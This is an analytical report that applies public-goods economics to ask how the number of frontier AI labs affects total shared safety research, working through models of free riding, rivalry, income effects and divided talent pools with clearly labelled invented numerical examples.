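# How the number of AI labs affects total shared safety research output

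## What counts as a lab, as shared safety research, and as the total

AI labs train the most capable AI models and research how to keep those models from causing harm. Some of this safety research helps only the lab that paid for it, but some also helps other labs, because the lab publishes it or shares it privately. Whether having more labs increases the total amount of shared safety research is mostly a question about public goods, which economists have studied extensively, though the AI industry adds its own complications.

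If a sixth lab opens alongside five existing ones, the world may not get more usable safety research, even though the sixth lab has a safety team. The other five can read its papers and may do a little less safety research themselves. The sixth lab may also have hired its team from the other five, so that the same people do the same work for a different employer. A sixth competitor may make all six labs more secretive. Even if total spending on safety goes up, the extra money may pay for experiments that someone else has already run.

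### Labs

Here, a lab is an organisation that trains its own frontier AI models, and n is the number of labs. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews the definitions of "frontier" in use and finds no agreement among them. Some are based on relative capability, some on capability plus risk, and some on the amount of computation used in training. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit use a relative test, defining frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a lab that stops improving its models can drop out of the count. Laws tend to use a fixed threshold instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a training run). According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in EU law and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York.

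The number of AI labs counted in 2026 varies by source. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) defines AI labs as companies that train frontier models and sell services derived from them, and names eleven of the main ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The list omits Amazon, which joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety, in 2024, and has since released an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), as Shivam (2026) reports in *AI in 2026*. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, graded eight in December 2025 (Tech Brew, *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*, 2025) and nine in summer 2026 (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

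Looser definitions give longer lists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes companies that significantly extend a model someone else trained. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and AMI Labs, which was at most one month old, in its table of major frontier labs. For general-purpose models, nine to eleven labs seems a fair working figure. A change of owner doesn't affect this count, so n stayed the same when SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, a merger described in *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*.

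### Safety research that other labs can use

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates safety research from capability research by purpose. Capability research makes models stronger, safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and both draw on the same chips as paying customers do. (Gan's model starts from a lab that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. These are assumptions of a scenario and should not pass for industry averages.)

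In practice, safety research and capability research overlap. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, lists safety work that can be separated from capability research fairly cleanly, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms. It also lists work that is hard to separate, such as reliability improvements, which make a model both safer and more useful. Any total for safety research therefore depends on where someone drew the line, and a lab that wants to look careful has a reason to count more of its work as safety research.

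Safety research counts as shared when labs other than the producer can use the results. Their access depends on whether the results are excludable, meaning that someone can withhold them. Results can also be rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less of them, or less value in them, for others. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A club good, such as a journal behind a subscription, is excludable but non-rival.

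| Item | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability method (a way to study what happens inside a model) | No | No | Public good |
| Open test suite for dangerous behaviour | No | No | Public good |
| Private safety classifier (a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs) | Not as code | Yes | Club good, with a club of one |
| Warning about an incident, sent to members of a forum | No | Yes | Club good |
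| An hour on a chip, a week of a researcher's time | Yes | Yes | Private good |

The last row is there because the inputs to safety research differ from its outputs. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, computing power, funding and talent are rival and excludable even where the knowledge they produce is neither. (The remaining combination, rival but non-excludable, is the common good, of which ocean fish are the usual example.)

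The private classifier is not shared research until its owner releases it or gives others access. Its entry in the first column is also complicated. Copying the code does not degrade it, but if customers choose a lab because its models are safer, the classifier is worth less to its owner once competitors have it too. The definition above counts this loss of value as rivalry.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a real counterpart to the incident warning, a March 2025 agreement under which member firms tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. According to the Forum's own *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had confidentially exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards). Labs outside the Forum get none of this information through it, but the same warning would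 be a public good if a member published it on its website. The producer often decides in this way whether a good is excludable.

### Four quantities

"More safety research" can mean more spending, more distinct findings, more knowledge that each lab can use, or a smaller gap between the amount of research done and the amount that would be best for everyone. One of these can rise while another falls. In an invented example, five labs spend $100 million each and each finding costs $10 million, so they produce 50 findings in total. Ten of these repeat another lab's work, which leaves 40 distinct findings. The labs publish everything, so each can use all 40.

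Now suppose a sixth lab opens and each lab cuts its safety budget to $90 million. The six labs produce 54 results, 11 of them repeats, which leaves 43 distinct findings. Competition has made the labs more secretive, so each receives only half of the findings it did not make itself. Each lab can use its own 9 findings plus half of the other 34, which makes 26. Suppose also that the best number of findings, beyond which one more would cost more than it was worth to everyone combined, rises from 60 to 66 because each finding now protects one more lab.

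| | Five labs | Six labs |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $500m | $540m |
| Distinct findings | 40 | 43 |
| Findings each lab can use | 40 | 26 |
| Gap to the best number of distinct findings | 20 | 23 |

The total rose when the sixth lab entered, even though every lab cut its budget by a tenth. Someone counting dollars or papers would report that the sixth lab helped, while someone inside one of the labs would report that it hurt. Evidence that individual labs do less when there are more labs therefore doesn't show whether the total rises or falls.

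In economic models, S usually stands for total provision (the sum of all labs' contributions), s for one lab's contribution, and z for the knowledge one lab can use. S and z are equal in a model with full publication and no repeated work, so it is easy to forget that they measure different things.

Public promises tend to be stated as amounts of spending, probably because spending is the easiest to count, but it does not convert directly into findings. Gan mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent systems, and a 2024 call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

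The gap is the hardest to measure because nobody observes the best amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the industry underinvests, and cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more or much more. This is some evidence that a gap exists, but little evidence of its size.

### Where the extra lab comes from

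The sixth lab could arrive in three ways, which differ in how they affect the total number of people and chips. This example again starts with five labs, but each now has 100 safety researchers.

An entrant might bring new money and new staff, say 100 people who did not work on AI safety before, which would raise the total to 600 researchers. The nearest real cases are large companies that fund models from their other businesses. Shivam gives Amazon's open-weight models and Microsoft's investment in its own models as examples. The money in such cases is plausibly new to the field, but the staff may well have worked in it already.

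A spin-off takes people from an existing lab. If 40 researchers leave one lab to start another, the total is still 500. Former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic in 2021, and the pattern has since become common. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research labs in two years, with $23 billion between them. They include Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by its former chief technology officer. Fewer than 35 percent of the 29 had released a commercial product, so it is doubtful that most of them belong in n yet. Real spin-offs usually combine existing staff with new money, and the parent lab can use its own money to hire replacements.

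The third way is a break-up, for instance one ordered by a competition authority. One lab splits into two with 50 safety researchers each, and they divide its chips and models without gaining any new resources. No frontier lab seems to have been broken up yet.

In all three cases the number of labs goes from five to six, but in a pure spin-off or a break-up the labs divide a fixed pool of researchers. Anyone comparing five-firm and six-firm industries will mix these cases together unless they also track where the staff and capital came from.

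### Free riding

To predict what labs will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and its result is worth $4 million to each of five labs, including the one that does the work, for a total of $20 million. A lab that paid for the project would get back only $4 million, so no lab starts it. If every lab did one such project, each would pay $10 million and receive $20 million, but each would do better by dropping its own project and using the other four. Free riding means contributing less because others' contributions are available at no cost.

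With a sixth lab, the project is worth $24 million in total but still only $4 million to the lab that pays for it. The labs still fund nothing, so total provision is unchanged but further below the best amount. The net gain they forgo on each project grows from $10 million to $14 million.

A forecast of zero shared safety research is too pessimistic. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) distinguishes a strong free-rider hypothesis, that people voluntarily provide virtually no public goods, from a weak one, that they provide less than the best amount. Experiments support only the weak hypothesis.

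Another reason, specific to AI, is that the private return is sometimes large enough on its own. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. The firm that solved it would win customers, so firms work on it without any concern for the others. If the project above were worth $12 million to one lab, that lab would do it no matter how many other labs contributed nothing. Research on rare catastrophes doesn't reliably give a firm an edge over competitors, so Trout expects the market to neglect it. Free riding should then matter most for the research whose absence would be worst, though it is debatable how sharply the two kinds of research differ.

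### How contributions combine

So far, the total has been the sum of the labs' contributions, not counting repeats. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) points out that this is one of several possible rules. The amount society gets may be the sum of the contributions, the largest one (best shot) or the smallest (weakest link). If five labs contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, the three rules give 15, 5 and 1. If a sixth lab contributes 2 units, they give 17, 5 and 1. A new lab cannot lower the sum or the maximum, or raise the minimum, unless the other labs change their contributions, which they may do.

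Summation fits work where each piece adds a little to what came before, such as more tests in a shared suite, more jailbreak reports, or small refinements to established training methods. Blomquist and colleagues put the joint development of safety assessment standards in this category.

The best-shot rule fits breakthroughs, such as advances in robustness or in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). Once one lab has proved something, a second proof of it adds little. In Hirshleifer's analysis, underprovision becomes more severe under this rule than under summation.

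The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, illustrates how the number of labs can matter. Every lab gets a benefit v if at least one lab does the project, and any lab that does it bears a cost b. If all n labs behave alike, each does the project with the probability p that makes it indifferent between doing it and waiting, which gives (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = b/v. If the cost is half the benefit, each of five labs acts with a probability of about 16 percent, and the chance that at least one does is 58 percent. With six labs these fall to 13 percent and 56 percent, so adding a lab makes the project slightly less likely to be done. The problem disappears if the labs can agree on which of them will do it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises experiments on the game, in which individual players do contribute less often in larger groups, but the chance that anybody contributes typically does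 not fall, contrary to the prediction.

The weakest-link rule fits precautions that protect everyone only if everyone takes them. Blomquist and colleagues put basic safety capabilities and monitoring in this category, because an unsafe system built anywhere can do harm elsewhere. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains that in a pure weakest-link game, each player's best reply is to match the lowest contribution among the others. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to contribute 5 units, and also for everyone to contribute 1. A lab has little to gain from free riding, since contributing less than the others lowers its own result, and Hirshleifer accordingly found underprovision to be milder under this rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in laboratory experiments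 and reported strong support for the ranking, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

For AI labs, the weakest-link rule seems to describe the use of safety research better than its production. The most careless lab can get a published method for free, but it still has to spend money and chips to apply it. Research can help by making safety methods cheaper to apply, provided the findings reach that lab.

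## Whether one lab's use of a finding lowers its value to others

When a sixth lab joined the five in the $10 million example above, the amount of shared research stayed the same but fell further short of the best amount. The economist Mancur Olson claimed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that as a group grows, the amount it provides falls further short of the best amount and also falls in absolute terms. *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (Chamberlin, 1974) separates these two claims. The shortfall grows in almost every model of the problem, but for many goods the amount provided does not fall. Whether it falls for safety research depends largely on whether a lab loses anything when other labs use the same finding.

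### Olson's argument

Olson considered goods that the members of a group cannot keep from one another. Each member compares the cost of its own contribution with its own benefit and ignores the benefit to the others. In a larger group, each member receives a smaller fraction of the total benefit. It also gets more from the others for free, which gives it less reason to contribute. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes Olson's conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

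The gap grows with the number of labs because each lab ignores the benefits to the others. With five labs, each ignores the benefits to four others, and adding a sixth lab raises that number to five.

The argument for an absolute fall assumes that each lab benefits less as its fraction of the total benefit shrinks. That is true if the total stays the same, since a sixth of it is less than a fifth. But in the example above, the total grows with each lab that joins and every lab's share stays at $4 million, so no lab has less reason to pay than before.

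Free research from others doesn't by itself reduce the total either. Suppose every lab wants 30 units of research done and doesn't care who does them. If a new lab does 5 units, the others do 5 fewer, and the total is still 30. Chamberlin points out that Olson considered only this case, where the others cut back one-for-one.

According to Chamberlin, two effects can move the total away from 30. An income effect pushes it up, because a lab that gets research for free is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on having more research done. It then cuts its own work by less than the others added. A congestion effect pushes the total down if users of the good get in one another's way, so that each gains less from it as the group grows. Chamberlin finds that the total rises with group size for "inclusive" goods and falls for "exclusive" ones.

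Both terms are Olson's. An inclusive good is one that newcomers can enjoy with little or no loss to existing members. An exclusive good has a fixed benefit, so when one member gets more, others get less. *Type of Goods and Collective Action* notes that Olson expected groups seeking exclusive goods to keep their numbers as small as possible. The same firms can seek both kinds of good. Airlines compete for a limited number of passengers, but a fuel tax cut helps all of them, and one more airline doesn't make the cut smaller.

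### Labs that bring their own budgets

An invented example shows how strong the income effect can be. Each lab has a budget w of 100, spends s on shared safety research and keeps w − s for everything else. It values the outcome at

(1 − a)·ln(w − s) + a·ln S

where S is the total from all n labs, ln is the natural logarithm, and a measures how much the lab cares about safety research. Let a be 0.2. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of anything is worth less than the one before. The research is non-rival, because every lab benefits from the whole of S however many labs there are. All findings reach all labs, and each new lab brings its own 100.

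A lab raises s until the last unit is worth the same in either use, which happens when (1 − a)/(w − s) = a/S. If O stands for the research that the other labs do, then S = s + O, and solving for s gives s = aw − (1 − a)·O. With these numbers, a lab on its own does 20 units, and it cuts back by 0.8 units for each unit that the others do. Since 0.8 is less than 1, the total goes up when the others do more. If all labs are alike, s = S/n, and the equilibrium total is

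S = naw/(a + n(1 − a))

The best total for the labs jointly is much larger. If every lab counted each unit's value to all n labs, each would do 20 units, and the total would be 20n.

| Labs | Research by each lab | Total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 40 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 23.8 | 100 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 120 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 200 |

Going from one lab to five raises the total by 19 percent, although each lab does 76 percent less. Over the same range, the total drops from all of the best amount to 24 percent of it. Olson's claim about the gap is therefore right in this example and his claim about the absolute amount is wrong. The labs themselves like the company: each of five labs can use 23.8 units of research and keeps 95 for other purposes, while a lone lab has 20 units and keeps 80. (The total would fall if the labs had to divide one fixed budget.)

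Lancaster (1996), in *Mixing Government with Voluntaryism*, derives the same pattern without assuming a particular formula. As a group of identical contributors grows, each gives less, but the total always rises, at a decreasing rate. The derivation assumes that the goods are normal, meaning that people want more of them as they get richer. Lancaster credits the result to Chamberlin and to McGuire's *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision* (1974). Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, found that the total also rises in McGuire's model when members have different preferences, given a further assumption about those preferences.

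In the example, the total stays below 25 units however many labs enter. McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing And the Equilibrium Provision of Public Goods*, explain that such a ceiling is the amount a member would need to receive from others to contribute nothing itself. A lab that could already use 25 units of other people's research would do 20 − 0.8 × 25 = 0 units of its own. In a large group, each lab can already use nearly 25 units of others' research, so each does almost nothing and the total settles just below the ceiling.

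Outside research also adds little to the total, because labs respond by cutting their own work. If a government institute published 10 units of safety research, a lone lab would cut its work from 20 units to 12, so the total would rise by 2. Five labs would together cut their work by 9.5 units, so the total would rise by only 0.5. Lancaster shows more generally that an outside gift always raises the total, by an amount that approaches zero as the number of contributors increases.

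Real labs have unequal budgets. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, because the one that loses money cuts its contribution by exactly as much as the other raises its own. Larger transfers change who contributes, which also changes the total. If the five labs above had budgets of 300, 50, 50, 50 and 50, the large lab would do 60 units of research and the small ones would do none. The total would be 60 instead of 23.8, with the same number of labs and the same total budget. At least in this model, the distribution of resources can matter far more than the number of labs.

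In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), Andreoni found that the model's predicted share of members who contribute shrinks to zero as the group grows. He treated this as evidence against the model because it conflicts with observed charitable giving. He later gave National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as examples of organisations the model probably doesn't describe. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he revised the model by assuming that donors also get something from the act of giving, such as a "warm glow" or relief from social pressure.

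For a lab, the counterpart might be credit for its publications or an easier time hiring researchers who want to publish. Even a small return like this removes the ceiling on total research. In the example, suppose that a quarter of the weight on safety research shifts from the total to the lab's own contribution, so that the lab values the outcome at 0.8·ln(w − s) + 0.15·ln S + 0.05·ln s. A lone lab still does 20 units, but each of five labs now does 9.1, for a total of 45.5, and each of six does 8.6, for a total of 51.4. No lab goes below 5.9, however many labs there are, so the total grows without limit. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) similarly shows that the average donation does not fall to zero in a large economy when donors give partly to make up for harm they cause, as with carbon offsets. A lab that studies safety because its own models create risks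 is in a comparable position.

### Goods that are partly shared

This report has so far assumed that a new user takes nothing away from the others. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) calls this property jointness of supply. A good has pure jointness of supply if it costs the same no matter how many people use it, as a bridge roughly does, and zero jointness if its cost rises in proportion to the number of users. Most goods are somewhere in between.

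Their example of zero jointness is a university department whose members share computer terminals. Half the members want to work at any one time, so a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A professor who donates a $500 terminal improves her own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. She would donate only if she valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. Larger groups do worse in this case, as Olson argued.

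Oliver and Marwell contrast the terminals with software they bought for their own research. The licence covered the whole computer, so they let everybody use it. The number of other users didn't affect their decision to buy it, because it changed neither the price nor the software's usefulness to them. With goods like this, a larger group tends to produce more in total. But if no member will pay for the good alone, group size makes no difference, so Oliver and Marwell attribute the dilemma to the high cost of such goods rather than the number of people who share them.

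A published safety method is like the software. Hands-on help is closer to the terminals, because if a team of specialists tests models for any lab that asks, each additional lab lengthens the queue. Oliver and Marwell had to invent a rule for the terminal example, that all terminals must stand where every member can use them, because goods with no jointness are usually excludable. Safety work is probably similar. If other labs' use of a finding would greatly harm its producer, the producer can often keep it private, and then it never enters the shared total.

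### When rivalry outweighs rising cost

A simple model can cover the range between the software and the terminals. Let each lab's benefit from the total S be v·ln S divided by n^ρ, where n is the number of labs. The exponent ρ is the rivalry in use. At ρ = 0, adding labs doesn't reduce the benefit that each existing lab gets from a given total, and at ρ = 1, doubling the number of labs halves it. Let the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit of research) be c·s^α for a lab that already does s units. The exponent α is the cost elasticity, so when a lab does 1 percent more research, the cost of its next unit rises by α percent. The constants v and c only set the scale.

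A lab does research until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs, so v/(n^ρ·S) = c·s^α. If all labs are alike, s = S/n. Substituting this and solving for S gives

S = [(v/c)·n^(α − ρ)]^(1/(1 + α))

The total rises with the number of labs if α is greater than ρ, and falls if α is less. An extra lab reduces what everyone gains from research, at a rate set by ρ. But it also spreads the work, so each lab does less and its next unit of research costs less, at a rate set by α. The logarithm affects how much the total changes, but the direction would be the same for any benefit that grows more slowly as S increases.

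With α = 0.5, an increase from two labs to eight has these effects:

| Rivalry ρ | Total is multiplied by | Each lab's research is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

In every row, each lab does less as the number of labs grows, and the equilibrium total falls further below the total that is best when all labs' benefits are counted. That best total is n^(1/(1 + α)) times the equilibrium total, whatever ρ is. Two labs therefore produce 63 percent of the best total and eight produce 25 percent, even at ρ = 0.25, where the equilibrium total rises by a quarter.

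Esteban and Ray reached nearly the same threshold with a different model, in which groups such as lobbies compete for a prize and each group's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. The prize has a public part, which each member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, which the members divide equally. A larger group is more likely to win if α is at least as large as the private part's share of what one member receives. They note that this share is also the rate at which a member's reward falls as the group grows, so it is equivalent to ρ.

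Their result changes Chamberlin's in two ways. First, if α is greater than 1, so that total cost rises faster than the square of effort, larger groups are more effective even when the prize is entirely private. Whether a good is inclusive or exclusive therefore doesn't by itself determine the direction of the group-size effect. Second, rivalry weakens as the group grows, because each member's share of the private part shrinks and the public part becomes most of what each member gets.

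Because of this weakening, an industry could pass through a range in which new labs reduce shared research and later come out of it. For example, a benefit might have a public part worth 1 to every lab and a private part worth 4 to all labs together, with α still at 0.5. With two labs, each gets 1 + 2, so the private share is two thirds, which is above α. With four, each gets 1 + 1, and the share is one half. With eight, each gets 1 + 0.5, and the share is one third. If these amounts replace v/n^ρ in the model above, total shared research falls by about 4 percent between two labs and four, returns to its two-lab level with eight, and keeps rising as more labs join.

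Members can be worse off even when the total rises. Esteban and Ray found that when the prize is purely private, each member of a larger group ends up with less, even if the group wins more often. Their groups also compete against opponents, while labs funding research do not. The agreement between the two thresholds therefore supports the logic of the rule but is not evidence that the rule fits AI.

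### Do labs have income effects?

A household has an income effect because, if its neighbours pay for a park, it has more money left for everything, including parks. A firm in textbook theory has no fixed budget. It borrows at the going interest rate and funds every project that returns more than that, so free research from a competitor doesn't give it more to spend. Marginal cost is then constant and α is 0. The total stays flat if research is entirely non-rival and falls if it is even slightly rival, so Olson's conclusion would be close to correct.

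Esteban and Ray reply that credit markets are rarely perfect, especially for money that a borrower might divert to a collective cause. A group member then has to use its own funds, and each additional dollar comes from a more valuable use than the last. The same is true of time, which nobody can borrow. They also show that in their model α > 0 exactly when a good is normal in Chamberlin's sense, meaning that a member cuts its contribution by less than one unit when the others add one. A firm can therefore meet this condition without having a household's tastes, as long as it contributes something scarce that it cannot quickly buy more of.

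AI labs have such things, since a lab's stock of chips and the number of people who can supervise a new research team are more or less fixed from one month to the next. It is less clear that α is large. In the budget example, the cost of research is whatever the lab gives up elsewhere, and the cost elasticity is s/(w − s). This is 0.25 for a lone lab that spends 20 out of 100 but only 0.05 for a lab that spends 5, because such a small expense hardly affects the value of the rest of the budget. Gan's scenario, in which safety gets 5 percent of computing power, would put a lab at about that level. The same shrinking elasticity produces the ceiling at 25. It also means that a little rivalry reverses the result. With ρ = 0.25, the total falls from 20 for one lab to 19.0 for two and 16.2 for five.

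A shortage of specialists could raise α, since a lab that wants to double its interpretability team may have to raise salaries or accept weaker candidates. But Esteban and Ray expect rising costs to matter less for rich groups that can contribute money than for poor ones that contribute time, and several AI labs have very rich parent companies. Nobody seems to have measured α for safety research, so a claim that the income effect protects total research output should carry little weight.

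One lab's new method can make another lab's next experiment cheaper or more informative, and the second lab may then do more research than it would have done alone. The standard models leave this out. Chamberlin used the term "superior goods" for goods to which a member contributes more when others do, and set them aside as highly unlikely. He is surely right about bridges, but where research works this way, an extra lab raises the total even without an income effect.

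### Which safety benefits are rival

The value of ρ depends on why a lab wants the research. The entries in the last column are rough guesses.

| What the lab gains | What changes when there are more labs | Rivalry ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A lower chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including its own staff | Nothing | Near 0 |
| A lower chance of a scandal that would shrink the whole AI market | Each lab has a smaller part of the market to protect | Up to 1 |
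| More reliable models, and so more customers | Competitors' models are just as reliable, so customers have less reason to switch | High |
| A reputation as the safest lab | Only one lab can have it | 1, or not shared at all |

The second row concerns public trust in AI, which is a pure public good in the sense that no lab uses it up. But a firm that cares only about profit values trust in proportion to the sales it stands to lose. If eight labs divide a market that two used to divide, each has a quarter as much to lose and so has proportionally less reason to fund trust-building research. This effect is weaker if the new labs bring in new customers.

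A reputation for being the safest lab is strictly rival, since only one lab can have it. Shared research can't produce it, because a finding that makes every lab's model equally safer leaves their ranking unchanged. A lab that wants to be first therefore has a reason to do safety research and a reason not to share it. The reason not to share is somewhat weaker if outsiders grade labs instead of ranking them. The Future of Life Institute gives letter grades, for example, and in principle every lab could get an A. But readers of such reports probably turn the grades into a ranking anyway.

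Most projects offer a mixture of these benefits. Better defences against jailbreaks help everyone by reducing the misuse of AI, and they also protect a lab from bad publicity that would send customers to its competitors. In Trout's two examples, the private return seems to be rival for hallucination research but not for research on rare catastrophes. If so, adding labs should do the least damage to the research that each lab already had the least reason to fund.

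### A new lab that cares more, or less

A new lab's founders may well have started it because they disagreed with their former employer about safety, so it may differ from existing labs, although assuming identical labs simplifies the algebra. In the budget example, five labs with a = 0.2 do 23.8 units in total. If a sixth lab is the same as the rest, each does 4 units and the total is 24.0. If the sixth is slightly more concerned about safety, with a = 0.22, the total is 24.4. The newcomer then does 13.3 units, more than half the total, and the other five do 2.2 each.

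With a = 0.4, the newcomer does 40 units and the other five labs stop, since 40 is above their ceiling of 25. The total rises by 16, much less than the 40 that the new lab contributes. In Lancaster's version of this result, a single altruist in a group of self-interested contributors raises the total by less than expected. The altruist also ends up transferring some of its wealth to the others, who spend on themselves what they no longer contribute.

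An entrant that cares less doesn't contribute. With 23.8 units already available, even a lab with a = 0.19 would do nothing. Lancaster, building on Andreoni, shows that as a group grows, the least interested or poorest members stop contributing first, until only the most interested or richest still contribute. As long as research is non-rival, an entrant that contributes nothing leaves the total at 23.8.

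Oliver and Marwell are more hopeful about large and varied groups. They assume that each member is willing to give a fixed amount whatever the others do, so a larger group is more likely to include someone who will pay for a project alone. If one member in a hundred would pay to connect a computer centre to an international network, about 10 percent of centres with 10 users would have a connection, compared with more than 60 percent of centres with 100. There are far fewer AI labs, but if one in ten would fund a certain project by itself, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five labs, 47 percent with six and 69 percent with eleven. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, the chance that at least one lab acts fell slightly when a sixth lab entered, because each lab was counting on the others. The two predictions differ only in whether labs hold back when they expect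 someone else to act, and a lab whose founders are committed to safety for its own sake seems less likely to hold back.

With rivalry, an indifferent entrant reduces total research. Suppose five labs fund research, and a sixth competes for their customers and uses their findings but does no research of its own. The sixth lab lowers the others' benefit from research without taking over any of the work, so a high α no longer helps. With ρ and α both at 0.5, an ordinary sixth lab would leave the total unchanged, but this one reduces it by about 6 percent. With ρ at 1, it reduces the total by 11 percent.

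## Dividing chips and researchers among more labs

In the budget example above, each new lab brought its own budget of 100. In practice, new labs often hire people who already worked on AI safety and rent chips that another lab would otherwise have rented. Labs can all use the same published finding at once, but they have to divide the available researchers and chips among themselves.

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or poor mental health. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she has moved to Anthropic, where she works on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend). Both labs can still read the research she published at OpenAI, but she now works only for Anthropic. Her new manager, Jan Leike, led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024.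 These moves did not by themselves increase the number of people in the field.

### A fixed pool

Suppose that n labs divide one pool of 100 equally, in an invented variation on the budget example. Everything else stays the same, including a, the weight on safety research, at 0.2. Each lab now has 100/n to spend, so the equilibrium total is

S = 100a/(a + n(1 − a))

| Labs | Budget of each lab | Research by each lab | Total | Best total |
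|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 20 |

Five labs do less than a quarter of the research that one lab did with the same resources, although they care about safety just as much. They free ride on one another, as they did in the earlier version, but in that version the new labs' added budgets made up for it. The best total stays at 20 because the pool of resources hasn't grown, and the labs would reach that total if each spent a fifth of its budget on research.

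An uneven split reduces research less than an even one. If one lab has a budget of 80 and the other has 20, the large lab does 16 units of research and the small one does none, compared with a total of 11.1 units for two equal labs. If the small lab is instead the original lab's safety team, which leaves with its budget of 20 and spends all of it on research, the large lab has no reason to replace the team. It does 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0 units, and the total is 20, as it was before the split.

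(All of this leaves out the race to be first, which may also change the share of its budget that a lab gives to safety.)

### What an entrant has to bring

Most entrants bring something new, but less than a full budget. Let W be the first lab's budget, and let each entrant add a fraction φ of W in resources that the industry did not have before. All labs then divide the enlarged pool equally. At φ = 0 this is the fixed pool, and at φ = 1 every lab has its own full budget. The total becomes

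S = aW(1 + φ(n − 1))/(1 + (1 − a)(n − 1))

Each new lab adds φ to the bracket in the numerator and 1 − a to the bracket in the denominator, so the total rises with the number of labs only if φ is greater than 1 − a. With a = 0.2, a new lab has to bring more than 80 percent of a full budget in new resources.

| New resources per entrant (φ) | One lab | Two labs | Five labs | Ten labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
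| 0% | 20 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 20 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 24.4 |

The condition is harder to meet when labs care less about safety. With a = 0.05, φ has to exceed 95 percent.

These thresholds come from the invented example and are not estimates. They also assume that a lab benefits from its own research only through its effect on the total. In the earlier version with a small private return, five labs match a lone lab's 20 units if each entrant brings only 30 percent of a full budget. So φ matters a lot, but the level it has to reach depends on why labs do the research.

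There is little evidence on the value of φ. In a forecast of senior hires at new labs, FutureSearch estimates that one entrant, Reflection AI, has roughly 320 staff. It finds few identifiable senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among them, though both co-founders came from DeepMind. FutureSearch also expects non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months to slow hiring from those labs. This suggests that an entrant can grow without taking many researchers from the leading labs. But its other hires may have come from elsewhere in AI research, and the figures don't separate out safety staff, for whom the market is much smaller.

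### Bidding for people and chips

New labs usually bring money, but money buys less research when more labs compete for the same researchers and chips. In the example with five labs that have 100 each, a sixth lab adds 20 percent to the industry's money but raises total research only from 23.8 to 24.0 units. If its arrival makes researchers and chips 1 percent more expensive, the total falls below 23.8.

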